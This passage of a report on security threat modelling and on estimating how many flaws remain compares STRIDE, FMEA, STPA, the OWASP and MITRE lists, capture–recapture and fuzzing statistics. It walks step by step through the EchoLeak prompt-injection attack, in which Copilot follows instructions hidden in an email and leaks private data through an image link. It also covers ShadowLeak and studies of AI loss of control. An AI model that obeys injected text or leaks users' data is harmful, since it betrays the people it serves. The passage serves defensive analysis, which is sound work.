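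It is more plausible that the other three were left out because it was too early. Agents that operate a screen were moving from research into products. The 2025 white paper recommends limiting which parts of a user interface an agent can touch, so the team evidently had these agents in mind, but the paper gives them no entry of their own. MCP had been public since November 2024, so the team could in principle have listed supply chain compromise and MCP abuse, but most of the evidence came later. MCP-related software accumulated 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, soon had 336 malicious plug-ins in its marketplace. Some attacks, such as one server overriding another, also depend on how people use the protocol, which was hard to know before they had started using it.

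The method could therefore in principle have found all seven, but that judgment relies partly on hindsight. The 2025 definition of prompt injection covers any data source that an agent reads, so almost any new attack fits the definition once someone has described it. STRIDE's cell for elevation of privilege at the agent had the same weakness.

### Lists of risks and techniques

OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says its entries respond to incidents. The first entry is agent goal hijack, followed by tool misuse and abuse of an agent's identity and privileges. A summary by the identity company Auth0 lists memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures lower down. In a cascading failure, one fault spreads and grows across a network of agents.

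OWASP's list has ten entries, few enough for a team to discuss in an afternoon, and working from incidents kept it up to date. It already included at least two of the problems that Microsoft added in June 2026, goal hijacking and misplaced trust between agents. It also covers cascading failures, which have no entry of their own in Microsoft's 2025 list. But nothing in it corresponds to organizational knowledge loss, which happens too slowly to show up as an incident. Microsoft's example is a company that forgets how to keep its own accounts because an agent has done them for years.

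ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE, lists techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It grew out of a table of attacks that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations put together in 2020. Microsoft (2026) cites the ATLAS entry for memory poisoning, AML.T0080, in a warning about outsiders who plant instructions or false facts in an assistant's memory. A shared number lets two companies recognise that they have seen the same attack. Because ATLAS lists attackers' techniques, it does not cover failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent misunderstanding the instruction "get rid of it".

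These lists all divide attacks by name. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue that names are not enough. "Poisoning" can mean planting false material in training data, a document store, a tool description or a memory, and each needs a different defence. The same hostile sentence may be harmless in a chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. They sort vulnerabilities into eight stages, from collecting the training data to maintaining the finished product, and note that many real attacks combine several techniques.

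### Starting from losses

STPA begins with the outcomes to avoid, so it can find harm that involves neither an attacker nor a broken part. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied it to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools for listing events, changing events and sending email. They identified the people the agent affects, asked what each values, and defined a loss for each value.

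In one example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why, which reveals the appointment even though every tool worked correctly. A strict STRIDE analyst would leave this leak out because no attacker is involved.

The analysis produced two requirements. The agent must leave private information out of its notices unless the user authorises it, and it must promptly tell every attendee about a change. The second covers a command the agent fails to give, a kind of failure that lists of attacks tend to neglect. Doshi and colleagues turned both requirements into precise rules and tested them on a formal model of the agent, using a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a certain length. The program quickly found a leak without the rules and found none with them. The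 guarantee applies to the model and depends on correct labels for what is private, and the team had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

Two other studies use STPA to examine loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to help safety staff look for causes of loss of control in the controller, the process it controls, and the sensors and actuators between them. They chose STPA because an AI system can be hazardous even when every part behaves as intended. Their prompts cover one simple control loop and leave multi-agent systems for later work. All six of Microsoft's novel security failures concern multi-agent systems, so the prompts overlap with Microsoft's list less than the two titles suggest.

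Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They decided against FMEA because it catalogues the failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that come from interactions between them. They used STPA instead and identified six losses, eight hazards and three controllers (the safety and security staff, the software engineers, and the agent).

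One of the unsafe commands is an order to stop the agent that comes after the agent has done harm. The warning may have sat in a queue, or the company's decision procedure may have taken too long. An FMEA would probably include a monitor that breaks down, but could easily overlook one that works as designed and reports half an hour late.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. With the first, they compared companies' published safety rules with a complete control structure and found a named role with the authority to expand an agent's deployment, but none with the authority to reduce it. With the second, they looked for harm that builds up through ordinary work. For example, an agent's code and tests, with any bias they contain, gradually become the standard by which the company judges the agent's later code.

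STPA's results depend heavily on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards, and they declined to rank their findings without data on how often failures occur. They also used a language model to suggest scenarios, and warn that this can skew which ones analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats such a tool as needing its own STPA, and derives 21 principles for the analysis the tool writes and eight for the system around the tool.

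| List or study | Unit of analysis | Size | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Abilities of agents in general | 27 failure modes | Slow harm to users and organisations |
| Microsoft, 2026 | The same, checked by attacks | 7 more | Disclosure of an agent's design as a step in an attack |
| OWASP | Risks seen in incidents | 10 risks | Faults that spread between agents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Numbering reaches at least 80 | A common name for the same attack in different places |
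| Doshi and colleagues | One agent and the people it affects | 2 requirements | A leak with no attacker and no fault |
| Carlucci and colleagues (STPA) | Control structure of one company | 6 losses, 8 hazards | Correct commands that come too late |

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's mail, files and messages. It closely resembles the mail assistant, except that in early 2025 it could not send mail on its own. That January, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot with a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public information.

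The email contained instructions to Copilot, worded to look like ordinary business. Nothing happened until the user asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material. Copilot then followed the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's device fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the outsider's server. The user clicked on nothing and saw at most a broken image.

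Reddy and Gujral match each step to OWASP's older list of risks for language models. The last column shows where the step belongs in the mail assistant's tree.

| Step | Defence in the way | OWASP entry | Event in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider sends the email | Filter for prompt injection | Prompt injection | Hostile text enters by mail |
| Copilot retrieves it with internal material | None | Excessive agency | Agent can read the private document |
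| Copilot puts private data in a link | Filter that removes outside links | Insecure output handling | Agent follows the text |
| Copilot presents the link as an image | List of sites that may supply images | Sensitive information disclosure | Document leaves by remote image |
| A Microsoft service on that list fetches the address | The same list | Insecure output handling; sensitive information disclosure | Document leaves by remote image |
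| The answer doesn't mention the email | None | Overreliance | None |

This is the second of the tree's four minimal cut sets. Copilot couldn't send mail, so the two that end in sent mail did not apply. A team that had copied its list of exits from the data flow diagram would have concluded that private documents were safe. The last step isn't in the tree because the theft works without it, but it would raise the detectability score in an FMEA.

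Microsoft's defences show that it had anticipated most of this. The filter for prompt injection missed the email because of its wording, and the filter for links recognised one way of writing a link but not another. The image rule was stronger because it was an allowlist, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. That service was another confused deputy, because the browser trusted it and the outsider chose what it fetched. To find the problem, someone would have had to check everything that the service behind each approved address could do, as with the compiler's new permission at Tymshare.

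Microsoft was already working on fixes for EchoLeak in April 2025, when it published its first list of failure modes. None of the list's 27 entries describes data leaking when an answer is displayed. OWASP's list for agents uses EchoLeak as its example of goal hijack, which covers the model's part in the attack but not the image that carried the data out. The image was arguably the better place for a fix, because a program can refuse to load outside images, while nobody knows how to make a model ignore every hostile instruction.

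Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before the public learned of it in June, and reported no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or "high". Under both ratings, an attacker needed no account and no action by the user.

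*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier chain of this kind in Copilot, reported in February 2024. An email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link, which the user had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Six months later, Aim Security had a version that needed no click. Amazon's assistant, Amazon Q for Business, had a similar way to leak data. Amazon closed it by no longer displaying links, which works however an attacker writes the link.

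Later agents have more exits. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's research agent collect private data from a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's own monitoring might show no trace of it. If the mail assistant could browse the web, its tree would have three exits and six minimal cut sets, and blocking remote images would remove only two of those cut sets.

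## Measuring what the list has missed

Teams usually discover that a failure mode was missing from their list when somebody exploits it, but it would be better to know beforehand roughly how many are missing. Researchers have tried to measure this by asking people to list the threats or accidents for a system where these are already on record, then counting how many they find. Statisticians can also estimate the number missing from how much two separate searches overlap or from how often testing still finds something new.

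### Students with a catalogue of threats

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE with 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. They had about 50 pages of documentation, a published catalogue of 12 threat trees and roughly ten days. They had also attended 7.5 hours of lectures, whereas most practitioners at Microsoft had two hours or less of training in threat modelling.

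Two security experts worked out which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and marked each report against them. They calculated two scores:

precision = correct threats / (correct threats + incorrect threats)

recall = correct threats / (correct threats + missed threats)

The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36, so the teams missed nearly two thirds of the threats they could have found. Each correct threat took about 33 minutes of one person's time, not counting the time spent writing it up.

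Teams varied widely around the averages. One found 53 of 55 threats and another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer did not find more. Most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and they did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder found more of them, so a team that finds the search easy should probably suspect that it has missed some.

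A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in one of the catalogue's trees, so a real threat outside the catalogue would have been marked wrong. The recall of 0.36 therefore measures how much of an existing catalogue the students covered. Their recall of all possible threats, including uncatalogued attacks, was probably lower.

In the third year, 16 students analysed a version with login and permission checks, and recall was slightly worse. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) later asked 45 students, most of them in pairs, to analyse a home monitoring system. Some worked through the diagram one element at a time, and the others one interaction at a time, such as a command from one part to another.

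| Study | Teams | Correct threats per hour | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years 1 and 2 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by element | 12 | 2.5 | 0.40 | – |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by interaction | 10 | 3.6 | 0.43 | – |

The two studies' hourly rates are not comparable, because the first counted each person's hours and the second counted each team's elapsed time. The drop in precision is also less dramatic than it looks, because Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat wrong if the students had left out its description or assumptions. One team handed in 63 wrong entries, mostly for that kind of reason. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall.

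In both studies, though, students reported fewer correct threats under repudiation and elevation of privilege than under most other categories. In the mail assistant's grid, prompt injection belongs only in the cell for elevation of privilege at the agent.

Recall gives every missed threat the same weight, but some threats matter more to a company than others. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, watched two teams of industry experts analyse a phone app that updates the software in vehicles. One team used ordinary STRIDE and ranked the threats afterwards. The other first decided which assets mattered most, then looked only for threats to those, and found twice as many high-priority threats. The STRIDE team found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Only one team used each method, and the second team had an extra member, so the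 difference could easily be due to the people. Still, a team with six hours will miss some threats whichever method it uses, so it seems sensible to look for the most important ones first.

### Two hospital teams and the same two drugs

Hospitals record what goes wrong, so researchers can compare a list of failure modes with real accidents. Shebl and colleagues did this with two teams from two English teaching hospitals. In 2009, each team did its own FMEA on how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then reviewed three years of incident reports and found 22 within the scope of the analysis.

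Thirteen of the 22 incidents were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two were prescriptions that gave the wrong route for the drug and seven were omitted doses. Neither team had thought of omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

Inaccurate drawings of the process don't explain this, because the main steps the teams drew matched those a researcher saw while following pharmacists around the wards for two weeks. The teams seem to have asked how each step could go wrong, but not whether it might fail to happen at all. Either HAZOP's guide word "no" or the first of STPA's four kinds of unsafe command, a command that nobody gives, would at least have prompted them to consider that.

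The comparison is limited because it covers only twenty-two incidents, and the nine unlisted ones belong to only two types. An incident database also contains only what staff noticed and reported, so other failures may be missing from both the lists and the database. One of three senior doctors who commented on the lists found more omissions, including allergy checks and a record of the patient's weight and age.

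The two lists also differed from each other. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises an earlier paper in which Shebl and colleagues compared them:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |

The teams disagreed completely about the five most urgent failures, and one team's risk priority numbers totaled nearly four times the other's. If the hospitals had acted on their own lists, they would have spent their money on different things.

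A second team is an obvious remedy, since it found about 33 failure modes that the first had missed, but it also takes a lot of staff time. Westgard quotes an estimate that a typical healthcare FMEA takes 96 staff hours, with eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half.

### Estimating the total from two searches

A second team's list also makes it possible to estimate how much both teams missed, using the overlap between the two lists. The method is called capture–recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals. Suppose someone catches 50 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. A week later they catch 50 fish again, and 17 have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, about 17/50 of all the fish in the pond have marks. Since 50 fish have marks, the pond holds about 50 × 50/17 ≈ 147 fish.

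For two searches that find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

The fish example uses the same numbers as the hospital lists. The two teams listed about 50 + 50 − 17 = 83 different failure modes, or 56% of the estimated 147, which leaves 64 that neither team found. The incident reports gave 13 out of 22, or 59%. The two figures measure different things, and with so few incidents the close match is partly luck, but both suggest that two teams of professionals missed about two fifths of the failure modes.

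Software teams can set up the same comparison on purpose. Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020), in *Vulnerability Forecasting*, mention a version in which reviewers find flaws in the code and leave them there to see whether the testers find them too. A company can also plant flaws. If a colleague plants 20 and the testers find 12 of them, the testers have probably found about 60% of the real flaws too, provided the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. Planted flaws will often be easier to find, because the colleague can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about, and in that case the 60% estimate is too high.

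Someone also has to decide when two entries describe the same flaw. This is fairly easy for bugs that a single fix removes, but hard for failure modes described in words. "Agent follows text from the mailbox" and "outsider causes unauthorised tool call" might be one failure mode or two. Treating a match as two different flaws makes *m* too small and the estimated total too large.

### A fuzzer and an AI system on the same code

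A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and watches for crashes. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares a fuzzer called Fuzzilli with Big Sleep, a system that uses a language model to read new code and write test cases for suspected flaws. Google runs both regularly on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. The comparison covers April to September 2026.

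Counting what each tool found took some work:

| What counts | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Of those, reports that led to a fix and were neither duplicates nor intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

Each tool is ahead on at least one row, so someone comparing them carelessly could have declared either the clear winner. They are nearly level on the last row, which is the fairest comparison.

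Groß puts the overlap between the tools at 25%. The natural reading is that a quarter of all the different vulnerabilities were found by both, but people also use "overlap" for the share of one list that appears in the other. The choice makes a large difference to the estimate (the numbers are rounded only at the end):

| Meaning of overlap | Found by both | Found by either | Estimated total | Unfound |
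|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of everything found by either tool | 16 | 66 | 102 | 36 |
| 25% of Big Sleep's 45 | 11 | 71 | 148 | 77 |
| 25% of Fuzzilli's 37 | 9 | 73 | 180 | 107 |
| 60% of everything found by either tool | 31 | 51 | 54 | 3 |

The 60% in the last row comes from separate experiments. Groß warns that comparing production reports tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that an engineer may fix a flaw one tool reports before the other tool can find it. Project Zero therefore also tested how much the tools' findings could in theory overlap, using vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and arrived at roughly 60%.

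That is a different set of flaws, so combining the 60% with the counts of 37 and 45 only illustrates the formula. The 25% rows are also only illustrations, because the formula needs a fixed population of flaws and V8 was changing throughout the six months. Leverett and colleagues make a similar point about fast-moving projects, where developers may add flaws faster than anyone removes them.

Still, on the natural reading of overlap, the same two tools and the same 82 reports could mean that 36 vulnerabilities remain or that 3 do. That difference matters to a manager deciding whether to pay for more searching, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how carefully someone has measured the overlap.

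### When the searches are not independent

Capture–recapture works if the flaws found in one search are no more or less likely than other flaws to be found in the other search. To see what happens when this isn't true, suppose a program has 100 flaws, 50 of each of two kinds. Each search finds 50 flaws in every case below, but the chances of finding each kind differ.

| Chance of finding each kind | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | Really unfound |
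|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for both kinds, in both searches | 25 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% for the first kind and 20% for the second, in both searches | 34 | 74 | 8 | 34 |
| 80% and 20% in one search, 20% and 80% in the other | 16 | 156 | 72 | 16 |

In the second row, both searches tend to find the same easy flaws. This inflates the overlap, so the team concludes that 8 flaws remain when there are 34. In the third row, the searches have opposite strengths, which reduces the overlap and leads the team to overestimate how many flaws remain.

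Two teams of people with similar training are likely to resemble the second row, as the hospital teams did when both overlooked omitted doses. A fuzzer tries inputs and a language model reads code, so they should be closer to the third row, and the estimate of 102 for V8 may well be too high. But both also find the easy flaws, which lowers the estimate, and nobody can tell from the counts alone which effect is larger.

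Flaws that neither search could find are worse still, because they don't affect the overlap. The formula assumes a fixed number of findable flaws, so it can give a reassuring estimate while an entire category goes unexamined. Fuzzers, for example, mostly detect crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with flaws in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, and these rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The contract leak is similar, because nothing crashes and only someone who knows what the user asked for can tell that anything is wrong.

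The error in the second row is the dangerous one, and it is the one to expect when a company's own staff do both searches. Stopping because of a low estimate is therefore risky, though a high estimate is still a good reason to keep looking.

### Behaviours seen only once

A team with a single search can still estimate what is missing if it keeps track of how often it sees each thing. Suppose it has tried *n* inputs, and *f*₁ of them produced behaviour that no other input produced. Now set one of the *n* inputs aside at random. The chance that its behaviour is missing from all the others is *f*₁/*n*. The next input is in nearly the same position, so

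chance that the next input shows something new ≈ *f*₁/*n*

This is the Good–Turing estimate. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing in a week-long run on a widely used image-reading program. Here, a "behaviour" is a path through the program's code.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input is new | Average wait for a new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 1 in 142,000 | 1.5 minutes |
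| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 1 in 1.3 million | 15 minutes |

New paths became about nine times rarer between hour 12 and hour 24 of the fuzzing run. Without the estimate, someone watching the fuzzer would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the time since the last new path. That time was 18 minutes at hour 12, which looks like a reason to stop, but only 31 seconds at hour 24, which looks like a reason to continue.

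The program never crashed during the run. A crash would have counted as a new behaviour, so after 24 hours the chance that the next input would cause one was at most about 1 in 1.3 million. A company could state this bound in a certificate. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a firm whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so the individual researcher decided, mostly from experience.

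A related formula estimates how many behaviours there are in all. It uses *S*, the number seen so far, and *f*₂, the number seen exactly twice:

*N* ≈ *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

After 12 hours the fuzzer had seen 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After 24 hours the estimate was about 5,200. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and hardly any new ones were appearing. The first estimate was too high and the second too low, but both were close enough to help someone decide whether to continue fuzzing.

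These formulas assume that the inputs are independent draws from one unchanging source. Many fuzzers break this assumption by design, because they build new inputs from old ones that reached new code. An estimate made just before a fuzzer finds a way into a new part of a program will therefore be too low. In the same program as before, fuzzing had covered 70.5% of the statements after 10 minutes, and extrapolation predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the program in the meantime.

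### Three language models on the same projects

The formula for the total also works with whole searches in place of single inputs. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security vendor Echo had three language models, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, look for vulnerabilities in three open-source projects. All three used the same framework and the same version of the code. They produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 potential issues by removing repeats, false alarms and problems that an attacker could not reach. One of these issues came from all three models, 20 came from two models, and 100 came from only one.

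With *n* = 3, *S* = 121, *f*₁ = 100 and *f*₂ = 20, the estimated total is

121 + (2/3) × 100²/40 ≈ 288

so about 167 issues would remain after three strong models had finished. The true number could be lower. These are potential issues, and any false alarms that survived Echo's checks probably came from one model each, which inflates *f*₁. It could also be higher, because the models learned from much of the same text and may well have the same blind spots.

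A team that asks a language model to write the FMEA table for its mail assistant should expect at least some of this variation, and will find it harder to measure. Echo could check findings against existing code. If the assistant hasn't been built yet, the team has no code to check against, so it can't easily remove the false alarms before counting how many entries two models share. Running several models still takes little effort compared with 96 hours of hospital staff time. The entries that only one model produces deserve the most careful reading, since they are either mistakes or threats the team would otherwise have missed.

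### A thousand tests without a failure

Often a test finds nothing at all, and the question is how much comfort to take from that. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were as high as 3/*n*, this chance would be only about 5%, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is close to e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. So after *n* clean trials, a team can say with 95% confidence that

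*p* is at most about 3/*n*

Suppose the mail assistant reads 1,000 outside messages in a test and never sends anything it shouldn't. Its failure rate is probably no more than 0.3%. But in a company whose assistants read 10,000 outside messages a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 failures a day. The team would need three million trials without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million.

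The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 messages are 20 attacks reworded 50 times each, they provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent trials, and the true bound is higher than 0.3%. If they are a sample of last month's mail, the result is some evidence about accidents in next month's mail but very little about attacks, because last month's mail may have contained none.

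### Why an attacker breaks the estimate

The 3/*n* bound and the Good–Turing estimate apply to the next input only if it comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and an attacker is a different source. Suppose one wording in ten million makes the mail assistant forward a contract. Ordinary mail might not contain it for years, and a test of a million ordinary messages would most likely find no failures. An attacker who knows the wording can send it every day, with a failure rate of 100%. The memory fault in the shared computers of the 1970s would have looked just as rare in ordinary use.

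An attacker who doesn't yet know the wording can search for it. Suppose the mail assistant that passed 1,000 tests has a real failure rate equal to the 0.3% bound. An outsider who sends 1,000 messages of the same kind then has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one success. A clean test therefore offers little protection against someone willing to make as many attempts as the testers did. An outsider who can run a copy of the assistant can make those attempts in private and use the result of each to improve the next.

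According to Böhme, the estimate applies only to an attacker whose resources are no greater than the tester's and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. It also covers only flaws that the tester's tools can recognise and inputs they can generate. The comparison on V8 suggests that an attacker could easily fall outside these limits. Fuzzilli and Big Sleep each found vulnerabilities that the other did not, so an attacker with a language model could still have had plenty left to find even if the fuzzer had almost stopped finding anything new.

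## The dispute over whether finding and fixing flaws can make a system secure

Attackers may still find flaws after defenders have almost stopped finding any, so it is unclear whether defenders can ever secure a system by finding and fixing flaws. Schell, a US Air Force officer who had broken into military computers with official permission, argued in *Computer Security* (1979) that they cannot. In April 2026, shortly after fixing 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release, Mozilla argued in *The zero-days are numbered* that they can.

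### Penetrate and patch in the 1970s

Schell belonged to a "tiger team", a group that tested supposedly secure computers by trying to reach information it wasn't authorized to see. The team found serious weaknesses in every system within hours or days. The owners then repaired those weaknesses and declared the system secure, a cycle Schell calls "penetrate and patch".

Multics, a shared computer system from Honeywell, had the best security design of the systems the team attacked. It checked whether a user was allowed to make a request before carrying it out, but the user could change the request in between. Honeywell built a new version that corrected every flaw the team had reported. The team broke into the new version too, through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

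Schell thought attackers would keep finding holes in repaired systems. New attackers tended to find new holes, even after earlier teams had found all they could. Most holes came from the difficulty of the design rather than stupidity, so the repairs were likely to have holes too. The designer also had to find every hole, because an attacker needed only one.

These are one person's experiences with a few systems, but the many variants in Project Zero's 2022 count support at least the point about repairs.

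The team also planted its own flaw in Multics, a trap door of fewer than ten instructions among about 100,000. It let in anyone who knew its password. Honeywell couldn't find the trap door even after learning how it worked, and shipped it to customers. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, add that it was discovered about a year after their report, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. Ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed it, because a tester would have had to enter the password by chance.

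Schell worried less about successful break-ins than about a team failing to break in and the owners taking this as proof of security. During the Second World War, the Germans similarly trusted their Enigma cipher machine because they saw no clear evidence that anyone had broken it, but the British were reading their messages.

### Why the flaws in Internet Explorer never ran out

Marcus Ranum brought the argument to ordinary companies in a 2005 essay, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. He objected to "enumerating badness" partly because bad programs far outnumber good ones. A typical antivirus program knew of more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs, so he argued that listing the 30 and blocking everything else would be far easier. This works well for programs on one person's computer, where the list is short and the computer's owner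 knows what belongs on it.

Ranum also argued that if penetrate and patch worked, people would have run out of flaws in Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, after ten years of finding two or three a month. Ranum contrasted the browser with Postfix and qmail, two mail servers that had very few flaws. Their designers had divided them into compartments with separate permissions.

Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) replies that demand for new products and features puts new code, with new flaws, into use every day. It claims that Windows 98 would have no vulnerabilities left if the whole industry had stopped development and spent ten years repairing it. That is optimistic, given what happened when Honeywell repaired Multics. But the reply weakens Ranum's argument, because a steady two or three flaws a month could come from an old program with an inexhaustible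 supply of flaws or from a program to which developers keep adding new ones.

The reply also describes better responses to a flaw than only patching it. If a tester guesses a user's password, the company should change that password and introduce a stricter password policy. If a tester takes over a server through a memory error, the company should turn on protections against memory errors on all its servers. Ranum's objection is much weaker when each discovery leads to a fix for the whole class of flaws.

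### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made a different objection in 2017. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a security expert distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from the security mindset. Someone with the security mindset looks for mistakes in their own assumptions, prefers designs that need fewer assumptions, and wants a short, solid explanation of why the system is safe.

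The dialogue's main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file in a protected part of the disk, which is safe only if nobody can read that part. Encrypting the file doesn't help much, because the computer needs the key to check passwords, and an attacker might steal the key too. Using seven keys stored in seven places would be little better, since an attacker who finds a way to read the whole disk gets all of them.

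The expert's solution is to store no passwords. The computer puts each password through a one-way hash, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse, and stores only the result. At login it repeats the calculation and compares the new result with the stored one. An attacker can read the file without learning the passwords, so the design no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

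Yudkowsky uses some large numbers to explain why imagining attacks isn't enough. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. The chance that a random input does so is

10^100 / 10^2,400 = 10^−2,300

Some flaws appear only on inputs that random testing would never find, even at a billion inputs a second until the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program might construct such an input in an afternoon, and the programmer may not have imagined anything like it.

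Schell's article describes an earlier case that complicates the password example. Multics already stored its passwords only in encrypted form and compared the encrypted versions at login. Schell's team copied the password list from a large university's system, broke the cipher and recovered every password. The short explanation of why Multics was safe had relied on the false assumption that the cipher could not be broken.

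Yudkowsky allows for this. The expert says that two true assumptions are better than one false one, and would still stop outsiders from reading the file in case the hash turns out to be weak. This is sensible, but it brings back the ordinary paranoid's protection of the file as a second defence.

Errata Security complained that Ranum's advice to do it right the first time is useless to people who don't know what right looks like. The same complaint applies to Yudkowsky, whose expert admits that no set of instructions can teach the security mindset. A company can give all its developers a STRIDE grid and check the next day whether they filled it in, but it has no such way to check whether they have the mindset.

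Someone also has to notice an assumption before removing it, which can be as hard as imagining an attack. The dialogue quotes a case in which companies sent mail from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, and assumed that replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some of which contained bank statements. The companies could have avoided this without a theory about attackers, but someone had to ask where the replies would go.

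Removing one assumption that a system's security depends on can stop many attacks, including ones nobody has imagined. Yudkowsky applies this idea to AI systems that might improve themselves. He would have such a system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for someone's approval. Developers could instead estimate how fast it might improve overnight and decide whether the risk is acceptable, but safety would then depend on the estimate.

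### Whether flaws can be unlimited

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, goes further than Schell or Ranum and argues from the theory of computing that the supply of vulnerabilities is in practice unlimited. The argument has four steps:

1. No method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved this, and it is known as the halting problem.
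2. A method that could identify the insecure states of every program would also reveal which programs stop. Therefore no such method exists.
3. Real computers have limited memory, unlike Turing's theoretical machines, but they have far too many possible states for anyone to check.
4. People should therefore expect every modern system to contain more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

The first step is a theorem. The second has a gap, because Spring assumes that a program that never stops must pass through infinitely many states, but a program can alternate between two states forever. The conclusion still holds because Rice's theorem, which Spring also cites, rules out any general method for answering non-trivial questions about what programs do.

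For the third step, Spring considers a program that can use 3.5 gigabytes of a phone's memory. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the number of states is

256^3,500,000,000 ≈ 10^8,428,839,878

Checking these states one at a time is infeasible, since cryptographers consider a search of even about 10^77 possibilities hopeless, but a proof can cover many states at once. Spring's own example is a loop that works on one kilobyte of data, which can take 2^8,192 values. A logical statement a couple of dozen characters long can cover them all. Spring replies that a large program would need millions of such statements, which could interact in about 10^1,028,912 ways. That is a good reason not to expect a proof for an ordinary program, but it matters less for a program whose designers kept its parts separate to make proofs feasible.

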